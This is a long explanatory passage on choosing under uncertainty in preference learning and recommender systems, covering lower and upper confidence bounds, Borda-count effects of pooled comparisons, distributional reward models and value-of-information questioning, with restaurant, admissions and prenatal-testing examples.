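The method sets the threshold so that the weights average 1. If four equally likely responses score 0, 1, 2 and 5, best-of-N always picks the one scoring 5. With β = 1, the threshold is 1.5, and the method picks that response 87.5% of the time and the one scoring 2 the other 12.5%. With β = 4, it picks the top-scoring response only 44% of the time and sometimes picks each of the others. Because the method limits how much more likely any response can become, its guarantee for a given β doesn't weaken as N grows. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the method's accuracy stayed roughly level or rose with N, while best-of-N's accuracy eventually declined.

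The best β depends on C and ε, which a designer usually doesn't know. Yu and colleagues also consider the method too conservative in practice, because it restrains every departure from normal output, including real improvements. They note that it struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

### How much caution to use

Too much caution also makes restaurant recommendations worse. With k = 1, A scores 65, so B would need a mean above 90 for the system to recommend it. If the predicted mean is right, a diner could miss a restaurant that is up to 20 points better than A on average. The system would be most likely to overlook new restaurants and unusual cuisines, because the model has the least data about them.

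Designers should choose k by checking the true value of the options selected with it, since Coscrato and Bridge's film results showed that tests on ordinary options can mislead. For best-of-N, the check should use the same N as the finished system. It should also use the same kind of task, since a mixture worked best on GSM8K and the penalty alone worked best on the other two benchmarks. Designers cannot copy k from another system, because *RewardUQ* found that different methods put their standard deviations on different scales.

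The strength of the penalty can matter a great deal. On GSM8K, final accuracy was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with 0.8. Yu and colleagues' appendix gives both weights as the setting they used, which makes the work harder to repeat, though the results fit 0.8 much better.

Designers who find k hard to judge can instead use Ben-Haim's method. They set the lowest acceptable result, then pick the option whose prediction could be wrong by the most standard deviations before the result falls below that level. If the diner needs at least 65 points, this margin is one standard deviation for A and 0.4 for B, so they choose A. If 50 is enough, C has the largest margin, at five standard deviations. The choice changes at 68.75 and 53.3 points, the same scores at which options tie in the table of lower bounds.

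### Errors that every ensemble member shares

The standard deviation in a lower bound is often estimated from the disagreement among an ensemble's members, which misses any error they all share. Suppose each reward model in an ensemble has a shared error with a standard deviation of 8 and an independent error with a standard deviation of 6. Each member's total error then has a standard deviation of √(64 + 36) = 10, but the standard deviation across members is only 6. Averaging five members reduces the error to 8.4, and averaging 100 reduces it only to 8.0. Adding members makes the estimate of the independent error more precise but doesn't help estimate the shared error.

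Shared errors can even make a penalty for disagreement harmful. If all the members learned from raters who liked long answers, three of them might score a long, wrong answer at 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, and a short, correct one at 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4. The wrong answer leads by 1 on average. The standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.4, so subtracting each answer's standard deviation from its average increases the lead to 1.3.

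Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and others, which found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward model errors but don't eliminate it. Ensemble members with different pretrained models and different training data should share fewer errors, though they take more resources to build. The predictor network requires only one reward model, but it has a related weakness. It uses that model's features, so if a correct answer and a subtly wrong one have the same features, both get the same penalty.

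## When the spread is disagreement between people or aims

A lower confidence bound guards against missing data. But B's spread could also come from disagreement. Perhaps some diners love it and others can't eat there, or one diner loves it on birthdays and hates it on a short lunch break. In that case, more reviews of the same kind won't reduce the spread, and the model may be right about B.

### How a majority favourite can have a lower average

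Suppose restaurant B cooks everything in peanut oil. Four diners in five like it slightly better than A, but the fifth is allergic to peanuts and has a miserable evening there. Everyone agrees about A and C. The points are utilities on a scale that all diners share, and comparisons alone can't establish such a scale.

| Restaurant | Value to 80% of diners | Value to 20% of diners | Average | Average chance of being preferred |
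|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 60% |
| B | 75 | 20 | 64 | 80% |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10% |

B wins 80% of its comparisons with A and 80% of those with C, yet its average is 6 points below A's. If the allergic diners valued B at −1,000, its average would fall to −140, but no comparison's result would change.

The last column is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda promoted as a voting rule in the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, not by average utility. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate score for each option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the theorem's central equation to Zermelo and gives a short proof.

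Training has found the best scores when no small change to any of them would improve the fit. For option a, this happens when

sum of predicted chances that a beats each other option = sum of actual chances

Each predicted chance comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. Adding one half to both sides, for an imaginary comparison of a with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of r(a) for every option. One option therefore scores higher than another exactly when its actual chances have a higher sum, which means a higher Borda count.

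In the example, the best fit puts B 0.70 above A and 2.60 above C. The model predicts that B beats A 67% of the time and C 93% of the time. Both figures should be 80%, but the sum is 160% either way.

Ranking options by average value and ranking them by Borda count give the same order if each option's value varies independently around its average with the same distribution. The rankings can differ when hidden context affects some options more than others, even if the majority favours the option with the higher average in every pair. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, option a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and c is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a beats each of the others 60% of the time. But b beats c 90% of the time and a 40% of the time, so b ranks first by Borda count, with 65% to a's 60%.

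In the college-admissions example, the minority who would gain are low-income students. Suppose they make up 20% of the chatbot's customers and the rest are well off. Mentioning the Pell Grant makes an answer 50 points better for each low-income student and 1 point worse for everyone else. The answer that mentions the grant is better by 9.2 points on average, but it loses four comparisons in five and so has the lower Borda count. Fitting a model to numerical utility ratings would recover the averages, if people could supply such ratings. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

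### What pooled comparisons leave out

The Borda count also depends on which options people compare. If three more canteens like C open, A's count rises to 84% because everyone prefers A to a canteen, while B's stays at 80%. A now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) on 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, using utilities they estimated from the answers. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

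A better training method can't recover the averages from the same data. Suppose half of people prefer x to y. Compared with getting y, those who prefer x might gain 3 points from x while the others lose 1, or they might gain 1 while the others lose 3. The comparisons split fifty-fifty in both cases, but x has the higher average only in the first.

That argument assumes that people always choose the option they value more. If they choose less consistently when the difference is small, their choices contain some information about how strongly they prefer an option. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much this helps when utilities lie between 0 and 1 and a parameter β measures how consistently people choose. At β = 10, a person choosing between two options that differ in utility by 0.1 picks the one they value more 73% of the time. At that level of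 consistency, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best achievable average utility. For large β, the guarantee from Borda count is at most about half the best possible guarantee.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee for large β. It looks for a mix of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mix. All these results describe the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

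Knowing who gave each answer helps more. Shirali and colleagues consider a panel with one member from each type of user, all choosing according to Bradley-Terry. When the panel is unanimous, the log-odds that it chose B over A equal the sum of the members' score gaps (B's score minus A's), so unanimous panels more often choose the option with the higher average score. Suppose four members score B higher by 1 and the fifth scores A higher by 5. About 59% of individual votes go to B, but 73% of unanimous panels choose A.

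But fewer than 1% of these panels would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, a method that trains a language model directly on such labels can reliably find the best policy only if it discards the panels that disagree. They suggest instead training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to detect hidden context. It gives each option a distribution of utilities across people and aims. One form is the mean-variance model. If μ and σ are an option's mean and standard deviation, then

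P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

In the peanut example, B beats both A and C 80% of the time, although everyone prefers A to C. Single scores can't fit this pattern, but score distributions can if B has a large σ and A and C have close means and very small σs.

The method doesn't recover the true averages. B's fitted mean is still about 0.84σ above A's, so choosing by the mean would recommend B. But B's 1% quantile, the value that only 1% of its distribution falls below, is 2.33σ below its mean, or about 1.5σ below A. Choosing by this quantile therefore recommends A. For a normal distribution, this rule is the same as using a lower confidence bound with k = 2.33, except that the penalty here is for disagreement.

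The categorical form gives each option a probability for each of ten evenly spaced utility values. The chance that a beats b is the probability that a's value is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. This form can represent two groups as two separate spikes, which a normal curve can't.

An explained-variance figure shows how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the options' means / (variance of the means + average variance within options)

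With the true values in the peanut example, the variance of the means is 16.9 and the average variance within restaurants is 161.3, so r² is 0.09. The choice of restaurant explains only 9% of the variation, and who is eating there explains the rest.

### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness

The main experiment used comparisons of chatbot responses. Some raters had judged which response was more helpful and honest, and others had judged which was less harmful. In the original data, a model could infer the aim from the type of request, so Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite aim. When GPT-3.5 and the raters used the same aim, GPT-3.5's labels matched the raters' labels 63% of the time.

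They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick chatbots into helping with harmful requests. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. They also tested how often the models agreed with human raters about which response to an ordinary request was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
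|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-variance, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-variance, by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious categorical model preferred the harmful response in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model trained on both kinds of label, but its helpfulness score was 2 points lower. The cautious rule produced all of the improvement, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when they chose by the mean. In the paper's worked example, the harmful response had a higher mean because it was more helpful, but also a wider spread because the two aims conflicted.

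The diagnostic also worked, as r² was lowest when the training data combined both sets of labels. For the mean-variance form, r² was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. The corresponding values for the categorical form were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. However, the relabelling created the conflict deliberately, so the test favoured the method. Developers who know which aim each rater had can train a separate model for each aim and decide explicitly how to combine them.

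### Is the disagreement lasting?

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that standard reward models give similar scores whether raters agree or are divided, while distributional models can identify the divisive responses. The mean-variance form identified them better with a revised training method than with the usual one.

But a wide learned distribution doesn't show that people have a lasting disagreement. If votes between A and B split evenly, perhaps half the diners always prefer A, perhaps each diner chooses at random, or perhaps nobody has a preference and the survey made them pick. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. Asking the same people twice identifies the lasting part:

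lasting disagreement = 2 × (rate at which different people disagree − rate at which people contradict themselves)

With a lasting split, the two rates are 50% and 0%, so the result is 1. If diners choose at random, both rates are 50% and the result is 0. The result is also 0 if diners have no preference, so identifying that case requires letting people decline to choose. The formula assumes that people's second answers don't depend on their first, but real diners may remember what they said. The paper's experiments use only simulated data.

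The system's best response depends on the cause of the spread. It can average out random choices and personalize when there is a lasting split. If people have no preference, that may be a reason to ask or abstain. A cautious rule based on pooled comparisons doesn't distinguish between these causes, so it could penalize a restaurant that people merely find hard to judge.

### Keeping track of who disagrees

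A separate distribution for each option doesn't record which people are at the low end. Suppose a conference has two equal groups of guests and needs a caterer for each of two days. Caterers P and Q are each worth 100 to the first group and 50 to the second, while R is worth 50 to the first and 100 to the second. All three have a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 25. But hiring P and Q gives the first group a total of 200 and the second 100, while hiring P and R gives each group 150.

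Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to distributional preference learning in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. Their method instead learns a set of complete reward functions, ideally including one that suits each group, without knowing which group each person belongs to.

The method starts with random candidates. To select one, it shuffles the comparisons and goes through them in order, keeping only the candidates that rank each pair correctly. If no candidate does, it keeps all the remaining ones. When two groups contradict each other, the comparison that comes first takes priority, so different shuffles favour different groups. The method selects many candidates this way, changes them slightly at random and repeats the process. The aim is a set of Pareto-optimal candidates, meaning that no other candidate gets all the same comparisons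 right and at least one more.

On the test with harmful requests, this method ranked the harmful response higher 17.6% of the time when it used the average of its reward functions. That was the lowest rate among methods trained on both kinds of label without a cautious rule. Using the 10th percentile lowered the rate to 15.0%, compared with 13.4% for the cautious categorical model, a difference of about three of the 187 pairs.

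The method's main advantage is in tasks with several steps. In a simulated maze where one group preferred the top door and the other the bottom door, it found a suitable policy for each group, while the comparison method did so for only one. The proof that each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal assumes that people never make mistakes, so it is less clear how well the method would separate real groups from careless answers.

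### Letting the spread depend on the situation

Knowing the occasion can remove disagreement, just as asking about chilli can. If a diner values B at 100 on birthdays and 50 on lunch breaks, a cautious rule that ignores the occasion would withhold B on birthdays as well as lunch breaks.

In *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026) train a model to predict how the whole distribution of preferences changes with context. They simulate a ride service whose drivers often choose their own routes. The system has data on each road's features and how often drivers use it, but not on what any driver prefers. It predicts a distribution for how unappealing drivers find each road, draws samples from it, and finds the best route for each sample. Training adjusts the distribution until the simulated routes include each road about as often as drivers use it.

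For a new set of roads, the system generates many possible driver choices and assigns drivers to riders by CVaR, focusing on the worst 5% of cases. Hudson and colleagues measured the squared difference between the assignments' predicted and true average costs. It was 2.4 to 114 times smaller than for a planner that knew the drivers' true average preferences but ignored risk, and 1.6 to 25 times smaller than for other cautious methods. This measures the accuracy of the forecasts, not the quality of the trips. The other methods' forecasts could be far off, but the trips were rarely worse than predicted.

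### Whom a cautious rule protects

In the peanut example, a low quantile leads to the right choice. If everyone is sent to A, four out of every five diners lose 5 points each, and the fifth avoids losing 50. A designer who knew the true averages would also choose A, without extra caution. The cautious rule partly makes up for comparisons not recording how much people lose.

It does so crudely, because the chosen quantile determines how large a group must be before its losses count. At the 10th percentile, the 20% with an allergy can veto B. If only 5% had the allergy, they couldn't veto it, even if they valued B at −100 and lowered its average to 66. At the 1st percentile, 2% of diners could veto a restaurant that everyone else loves.

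A cautious rule can also withhold what a minority values most. The table shows the effects of the grant answer measured in two ways, first by how well off students end up and then by the change compared with leaving the grant out.

| Measure and answer | Well-off students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final position, grant left out | 80 | 20 | 68 | 20 |
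| Final position, grant mentioned | 79 | 70 | 77.2 | 70 |
| Change, grant left out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change, grant mentioned | −1 | +50 | 9.2 | −1 |

Mentioning the grant scores better on average under both measures. At the 10th percentile, mentioning it scores better under the first measure, but leaving it out scores better under the second. Comparisons can't show which measure is right, because a student would make the same choices under either.

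A distributional model would probably learn something closer to the second measure. Most students would rank the grant answer below the alternatives and a minority would rank it above them, so the model would give that answer a wide spread. A cautious rule would then penalize it and fall back on an answer that harms the low-income students. The rule worked on harmful requests because the safe response was an acceptable fallback.

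### Personalizing instead

If the system can identify allergic diners, it can send them to A and everyone else to B. The average is then 74, compared with 70 for sending everyone to A. Each allergic diner it misses goes to B and loses 50 points, so the advantage disappears if it misses 40% of them. If it misses 10%, the average is still 73, but 2% of all diners have a very bad evening.

The system doesn't need to be certain whether a diner has the allergy. If the probability is p, B is worth 75 − 55p on average, which is more than A's 70 when p is below about 9%. The system takes an ordinary average for each diner separately, so the 20% who have the allergy no longer determine what everyone else gets.

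Learning a separate model for every user would take too much data. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that represent each person's preferences with a few numbers in a shared model and estimate those numbers from a handful of choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a method for inferring a new person's reward function from a few examples without building a separate model for them.

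Personalizing can cause problems besides mistakes. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Shirali and colleagues add that one policy for everyone may be better where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

Sometimes there is also little to gain from learning more about each user. If the admissions chatbot knew every student's income and mentioned the grant only to those who needed it, the average would be 78, compared with 77.2 if it mentioned the grant to everyone. An extra 0.8 points may not justify asking teenagers what their parents earn.

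## Asking first, offering several options and learning over time

Learning each student's income would raise the admissions chatbot's average by 0.8 points. That figure is a value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. A system can calculate it before asking anything, because it needs only the possible answers, their probabilities and the choice it would make after each one:

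value of information = average over the answers of the best expected utility after each answer − best expected utility now

If the points in the restaurant example are utilities, learning the true values of A and B before choosing would raise the average from B's 75 to 82.9. The information is worth about 7.9 points, the same as B's expected regret, so a question isn't worth asking if the time and trouble of answering it would lower the diner's utility by more than that.

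Most questions reveal less. The table shows the value of some partial answers.

| What the system learns | Value in points |
|---|---|
| The true value of A | 0.4 |
| The true value of B | 7.7 |
| The true value of C | 0.0 |
| Whether B is worth more than 70 | 7.7 |
| Whether B is worth more than 90 | 4.7 |
| Whether B is worth more than 110 | 0.0 |

Learning more about C has no value, because C would have to be worth more than 75 to change the recommendation, and that is 7.5 standard deviations above its mean. The question about 110 has no value either, because a yes confirms B and a no lowers B's mean only to 70.9, which is still above A's. The question about 70 is worth as much as learning B's exact value, because the choice depends only on whether B is above or below 70.

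The value of asking also depends on who can answer. In the earlier breakdown of B's spread, 20 points of standard deviation came from ignorance of the restaurant and 15 from differences between diners. Reviews can reveal only the restaurant's average, so they are worth at most 5.7 points, however many there are. Finding out how this diner's taste differs from the average is worth at most 3.8 points on its own. If the diner answers the question about 70 wrongly 10% of the time, its value falls from 7.7 to 5.6 points.

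### Choosing questions for prenatal testing

Chajewska and colleagues built their system for advising on prenatal tests around this calculation. The system starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from those of earlier patients, and then repeats four steps:

1. It finds the strategy with the highest expected utility, using the mean utility of each outcome.
2. It estimates the expected loss from stopping now. To do this, it draws many plausible utility functions, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how far the current strategy falls short.
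3. If the expected loss is below a threshold, it recommends the current strategy. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information.
4. It rules out the utility functions that contradict the answer and returns to the first step.

As in regret-based questioning, each question uses a gamble on the best and worst outcomes to find out whether another outcome is worth more than some number s, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable s to ask about is always a point where two strategies tie, which is why 70 is the right number to ask about in the restaurant example.

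A prenatal testing strategy is a choice of which test to take, if any, and whether to end the pregnancy after each possible result. The tests detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, but they raise the risk of miscarriage. Doctors had often recommended testing to every woman over 35, as if they all valued the outcomes the same way. In the model, the best strategy depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

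Chajewska and colleagues used the utility functions of 51 pregnant women, collected in an earlier study. They estimated the distribution from four-fifths of the women and tested the system on the rest, taking the answers to its questions from each woman's recorded utilities. The ranges in the table cover mothers of different ages.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
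| Most questions for anyone | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss of utility | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest loss of utility | 0.28 | 0.087 |

These interviews are very short for a model with 108 outcomes, since the standard method asks several questions about each outcome. They were also fairly easy, because people find a gamble hardest to judge when they are nearly indifferent, and the first question was on average 0.41 away from indifference. The system usually overestimated its loss, so it was more likely to ask too many questions than too few.

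The largest losses are more worrying. A loss of 0.28 is more than a quarter of the distance between the best outcome and the worst, and it happened because the stopping rule controls only the average loss. For a decision like this one, asking four or five more questions seems worthwhile to reduce the largest loss to 0.087. The trial was also easier than clinical use would be, because it relied on recorded utilities, which are always consistent, whereas real patients often contradict themselves.

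### When no single answer would change the choice

Looking only one question ahead can make useful questions seem worthless. Suppose A is worth exactly 70, and a sushi counter is worth 30, plus 25 if the diner likes raw fish and another 25 if they like sitting at a counter. Each preference has an independent 50% chance of being true, so the sushi counter is worth 55 on average. If the diner says they like raw fish, its average rises to 67.5, which is still below A's value. The same is true of the question about seating, so each question has a value of zero on its own. But if the diner says yes to both, the sushi counter is worth 80, which is 10 more than A. This happens a quarter of the time, so asking both questions is worth 2.5 points on average.

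Asking is worthwhile if each question subtracts 1 point. The system asks about raw fish first, and asks about seating only if the diner says yes. On average, it asks 1.5 questions and the diner ends up 1 point better off than if it hadn't asked.

Boutilier therefore treats the whole conversation as one decision problem. The hidden state is the person's utility function, each question carries a penalty and a chance of a wrong answer, and a recommendation ends the conversation. The value of a question includes the value of the questions it might lead to. The problem can't be solved exactly because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and gambles, so he trains an approximation in advance and uses it to pick questions quickly during the conversation.

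The stopping rule of Chajewska and colleagues avoids part of this problem. It compares the threshold with the expected loss, which is the value of learning everything. The expected loss in the sushi example is 2.5 points, so a system with a threshold of 1 would keep asking. But it would have no good way to choose the first question, because every question would have a one-step value of zero.

### Language models that ask questions

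A language model can ask about almost anything, so it has no fixed list of questions to score. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, have the model propose the questions and then choose between them by expected information gain. This measure uses entropy, which is 0 bits for an answer that is certain in advance and 1 bit for a fair coin toss:

information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer once the person's profile is known

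Suppose that, averaged over its plausible profiles, the system predicts yes and no with equal probability, so the first term is 1 bit. If half the profiles imply a 90% chance of yes and the other half a 10% chance, the second term is 0.47 bits and the information gain is 0.53 bits. If every profile implies a 50% chance, the second term is 1 bit and the gain is zero. Asking a film fan about ice cream can have this result, because the answer is hard to predict but gives no information about their taste in films.

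The method generates many candidate profiles with the language model and discards any that conflict with the user's earlier answers. This filter matters because even GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, often suggested candidates that the user had already ruled out. The method treats the remaining candidates as equally likely, scores about a dozen possible questions against them, asks the best one and repeats the process.

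Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on 20 Questions with six language models and three sets of 100 targets. It raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting the model to ask good questions. When GPT-4o had to identify celebrities, it succeeded 45% of the time with simple prompting, 64% when it picked the question with the least predictable answer, and 86% with the full method. Removing the filter from the full method lowered the success rate to 52%.

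The gain was smaller for film preferences. A language model simulated 200 users, each defined by a paragraph about their tastes, and the system could ask each user five multiple-choice questions before recommending ten films. The simulated users rated the full method's films higher than those from simple prompting. Choosing the questions with the least predictable answers brought no improvement. Because the ratings came from the same model that simulated the users, the test doesn't show what real viewers would think of the films.

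In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) choose questions by how much information each gives about the answers the system will have to predict, rather than about the person's whole profile. The system summarises a person's values in 32 numbers, each with an uncertainty. It stops asking when the best remaining question offers less than a set fraction of the information the first one offered.

They tested it on 848 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, with 131 questions available. Asking one question gave 43.5% of the accuracy improvement possible from having all the answers, and asking two gave 70.1%. The system stopped after about eight questions, when it had reached 93.5%. The standard method for adaptive questionnaires, which places each person on a single scale, reached at most 42.2% at its own stopping point. The system's lead was only 1.65 percentage points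 of accuracy, so these shares make it look larger than it is.

The results on the other datasets were closer. On a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, VISTA achieved 62.5% of the improvement with roughly a quarter of the 33 questions, and the standard method did about as well with slightly more questions. On simulated food preferences, the standard method stopped after 10 comparisons with 93.4% of its own full improvement, while VISTA took 14.7 comparisons to reach 95.6%.

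### Information that improves the decision

Both systems choose questions by how much information the answer should give, which can differ greatly from how much it improves the recommendation. Suppose B is worth 80 to most diners but 20 to the one in ten who has a peanut allergy, while A is worth 70 to everyone. Asking about the allergy yields only 0.47 bits on average, because the answer is probably no. But an allergic diner gains 50 points by getting A instead of B, so the question is worth 5 points on average. Asking whether C is worth more than 60 yields a full bit but doesn't improve the recommendation.

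*VISTA* avoids some useless questions by focusing on the answers it has to predict, but it may still ask about uncertain predictions that don't affect any choice. Its stopping rule depends on how much information is left and doesn't take the stakes into account, so it would stop at the same point whether the person was choosing a film or an operation.

An earlier experiment measured how much this difference can matter. Simpson, Gao and Gurevych (2019), in *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation*, built a system that searches for the best answer to a question from an online forum. Each question had 100 candidate answers, and a simulated user compared ten pairs of them. The system started with scores from a trained model and updated them with a Gaussian process. One strategy picked the pair with the highest expected information gain. Another compared the current favourite, b, with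 the candidate a that had the greatest expected improvement:

expected improvement = average of max(0, value of a − value of b)

With B as the favourite, this is 7.9 points for A and 4.2 for C, so the system would ask the diner to compare B with A. The table shows how often the top-ranked answer was the one the asker had accepted.

| Strategy | Apple forum | Cooking forum | Travel forum |
|---|---|---|---|
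| No comparisons | 31.8% | 47.8% | 53.3% |
| Ten random pairs | 35.2% | 48.9% | 55.6% |
| Ten pairs by information gain | 30.2% | 37.2% | 46.9% |
| Ten pairs by expected improvement | 61.5% | 75.0% | 78.4% |

Asking questions to gain information made the recommendations worse than asking none. Simpson and colleagues explain that the system spent its early comparisons on poor candidates with uncertain scores. The winner of each comparison moved up the ranking, sometimes past better answers that the system hadn't yet asked about. With a different starting model, this strategy did even worse, and accuracy fell from 40–62% to 8–14%.

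In a second task, the system ranked 10,000 candidate summaries of news stories after 20 comparisons. Expected improvement was best at finding good summaries, but other strategies scored the whole collection more accurately. It is therefore a reasonable choice when the user wants one summary, but a poor one if the scores will later be used for something else. Both tasks used simulated users that preferred text sharing more words with a reference answer, so the size of expected improvement's advantage may not carry over to real people.

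### Offering several options

A system can also hedge by showing several options and letting the person choose. In the chilli example, B is worth 100 or 50 with equal chances, depending on whether the diner likes chilli, and A is worth 70 either way. Suppose a second spicy restaurant, E, is worth 98 to a diner who likes chilli and 52 to one who doesn't. B and E both average 75, so a system that lists the two restaurants with the highest averages would show B and E. A diner who picks the better one gets 100 or 52, for an average of 76. If the system shows B and A instead, the diner gets 100 or 70, for an average of 85. A is the better addition to B despite its lower average because it is worth more than E to a diner who dislikes chilli.

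The system also learns about the diner's preferences from which option they choose. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, prove that the best list to recommend is at least as good a question as any other list of the same size, so the system doesn't have to choose between serving the diner now and learning the most from their choice.

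The example shows why. If the system offers B and E, a choice of B shows that the diner likes chilli, and a choice of E shows that they don't. The system would still recommend B after the first choice but would recommend A after the second, so the pair is worth 85 as a question, although only 76 as a recommendation. Replacing each restaurant in the pair with the one the system would recommend after the diner chose it gives B and A, which are worth 85 as a recommendation.

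The same replacement works for any list, so a list's value as a question can never exceed the value of the best recommendation list. That best list is worth at least as much when used as a question, because the system can always go on to recommend whatever the diner picked. The best recommendation list is therefore also a best question, and a system has no reason to ask diners about imaginary restaurants. But a list can be a best question without being the best recommendation. B and E are as good a question as B and A, but a worse recommendation.

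The theorem assumes that the person wants one item and can tell which of those shown is best. It also assumes that the system asks only one question before the final recommendation, so the best recommendation list may not be the best first question in a longer conversation. If people choose wrongly at a constant rate, the result still holds as long as the system may also use a shorter list. If they choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the best recommendation list is only nearly optimal as a question.

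Viappiani and Boutilier calculate how much such errors can reduce utility. If the log-odds of choosing the better of two options are γ times the difference in utility, the average loss is at most 0.28/γ. Mistakes are common only between options of similar value, where they do little harm. For example, if people choose the better of two restaurants 73% of the time when it is better by 10 points, γ is 0.1 and the average loss is at most 2.8 points.

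Finding the best list is slow when there are many options, so the paper also tests a shortcut that adds one option at a time, always the one that improves the list most. If people make no mistakes, a list of two built this way has at least 75% of the best possible value, and a longer one at least 63%. With a database of 187 rental homes, the shortcut took 0.07 seconds to build a list of three, while an exact search took 98. With lists of two, the shortcut found the simulated user's best home after about 10 to 15 choices, almost as quickly as the exact method. Lists of the three homes with the highest averages did poorly in the early rounds but caught up later.

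When simulated users made mistakes, the value of the shortcut's lists peaked at eight homes and then slowly fell, because each extra home was another one to choose by mistake. With noisy choices among houses in Boston, the shortcut also got stuck on an inferior house in a few runs. All these simulated users had utility functions of the form the system assumed, but people choosing a home may not know what they want until they visit a few.

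### Why repetition turns the penalty into a bonus

Uncertainty about an option either lowers its value or has no effect on it when a system makes only one recommendation. If the system recommends repeatedly to the same person, uncertainty can be a reason to recommend an option, because trying it shows whether to recommend it again.

Suppose A is always worth 70 points. B's expected value is 65, with a standard deviation of 20, and a single visit reveals its true value. On the first visit to B, the diner loses an average of 5 points compared with going to A. After that, the diner can choose whichever is better, which adds an average of 5.7 points per dinner, so even one more dinner is enough to justify the trial. Over ten dinners, trying B first gains about 47 points. If a visit gives only rough evidence, with an error of 15 points, the later gain falls to 4.2 points per dinner, and it takes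 two more dinners to make up for the initial loss.

An upper confidence bound turns this reasoning into a simple rule. It scores each option by its mean plus a multiple of its uncertainty, the reverse of the lower confidence bound. With a multiple of 1 and the original restaurant table, A scores 75, B 100 and C 62. One common version for clicks, which Bouneffouf (2014), in *R-UCB*, uses, is

score = click rate + √(2 ln t / n)

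Here t counts all recommendations so far and n counts those of this item. After 110 recommendations, an item that users clicked 30 times out of 100 scores 0.61, and one that they clicked twice out of 10 scores 1.17, so the system shows the second item next. If that item's click rate stays at 20%, its bonus shrinks each time the system shows it, and the first item eventually scores higher.

Thompson sampling uses randomness to get a similar effect. It draws one value from each option's distribution and recommends the option with the highest draw, so the chance of recommending an option equals the model's probability that the option is best. With the three restaurants, it would pick B about 58% of the time, A 41% and C 1%. As evidence builds up, the distributions narrow and the system settles on one restaurant.

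The bonus should reflect only epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more visits can reduce. If B's spread comes from a kitchen that is good on some nights and bad on others, further visits won't reduce it, and a bonus based on the full 25 points would keep sending the diner back needlessly. The bonus should also shrink as fewer choices remain and reach zero at the last dinner, when there are no later choices to improve. In Simpson and colleagues' forum experiment, a strategy based partly on Thompson sampling was less accurate after ten comparisons than one that picked pairs at random, which shows the risk of exploring too much in a short interaction.

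### Exploring less when the stakes are high

A poor suggestion does more harm in some situations than in others. Bouneffouf's system recommends documents on a phone, and a user on the way to an important meeting has no time for an irrelevant one. The system usually picks the document with the highest upper confidence bound, but with probability ε it picks one at random. It sets ε from the risk level R of the situation, which runs from 0 to 1:

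ε = ε_max − R × (ε_max − ε_min)

If the limits are 0.5 and 0.1, the system explores at random 46% of the time when the risk is 0.1 and 14% of the time when it is 0.9. It never stops exploring entirely, because its choices in risky situations would then stop improving.

The risk level combines three estimates. The first uses ratings of how risky particular places, times and companions are. The second measures how similar the situation is to known critical ones. The third treats a low click rate as a sign of risk. This is doubtful, since people may also click rarely because the recommendations are bad, in which case the system needs to explore more.

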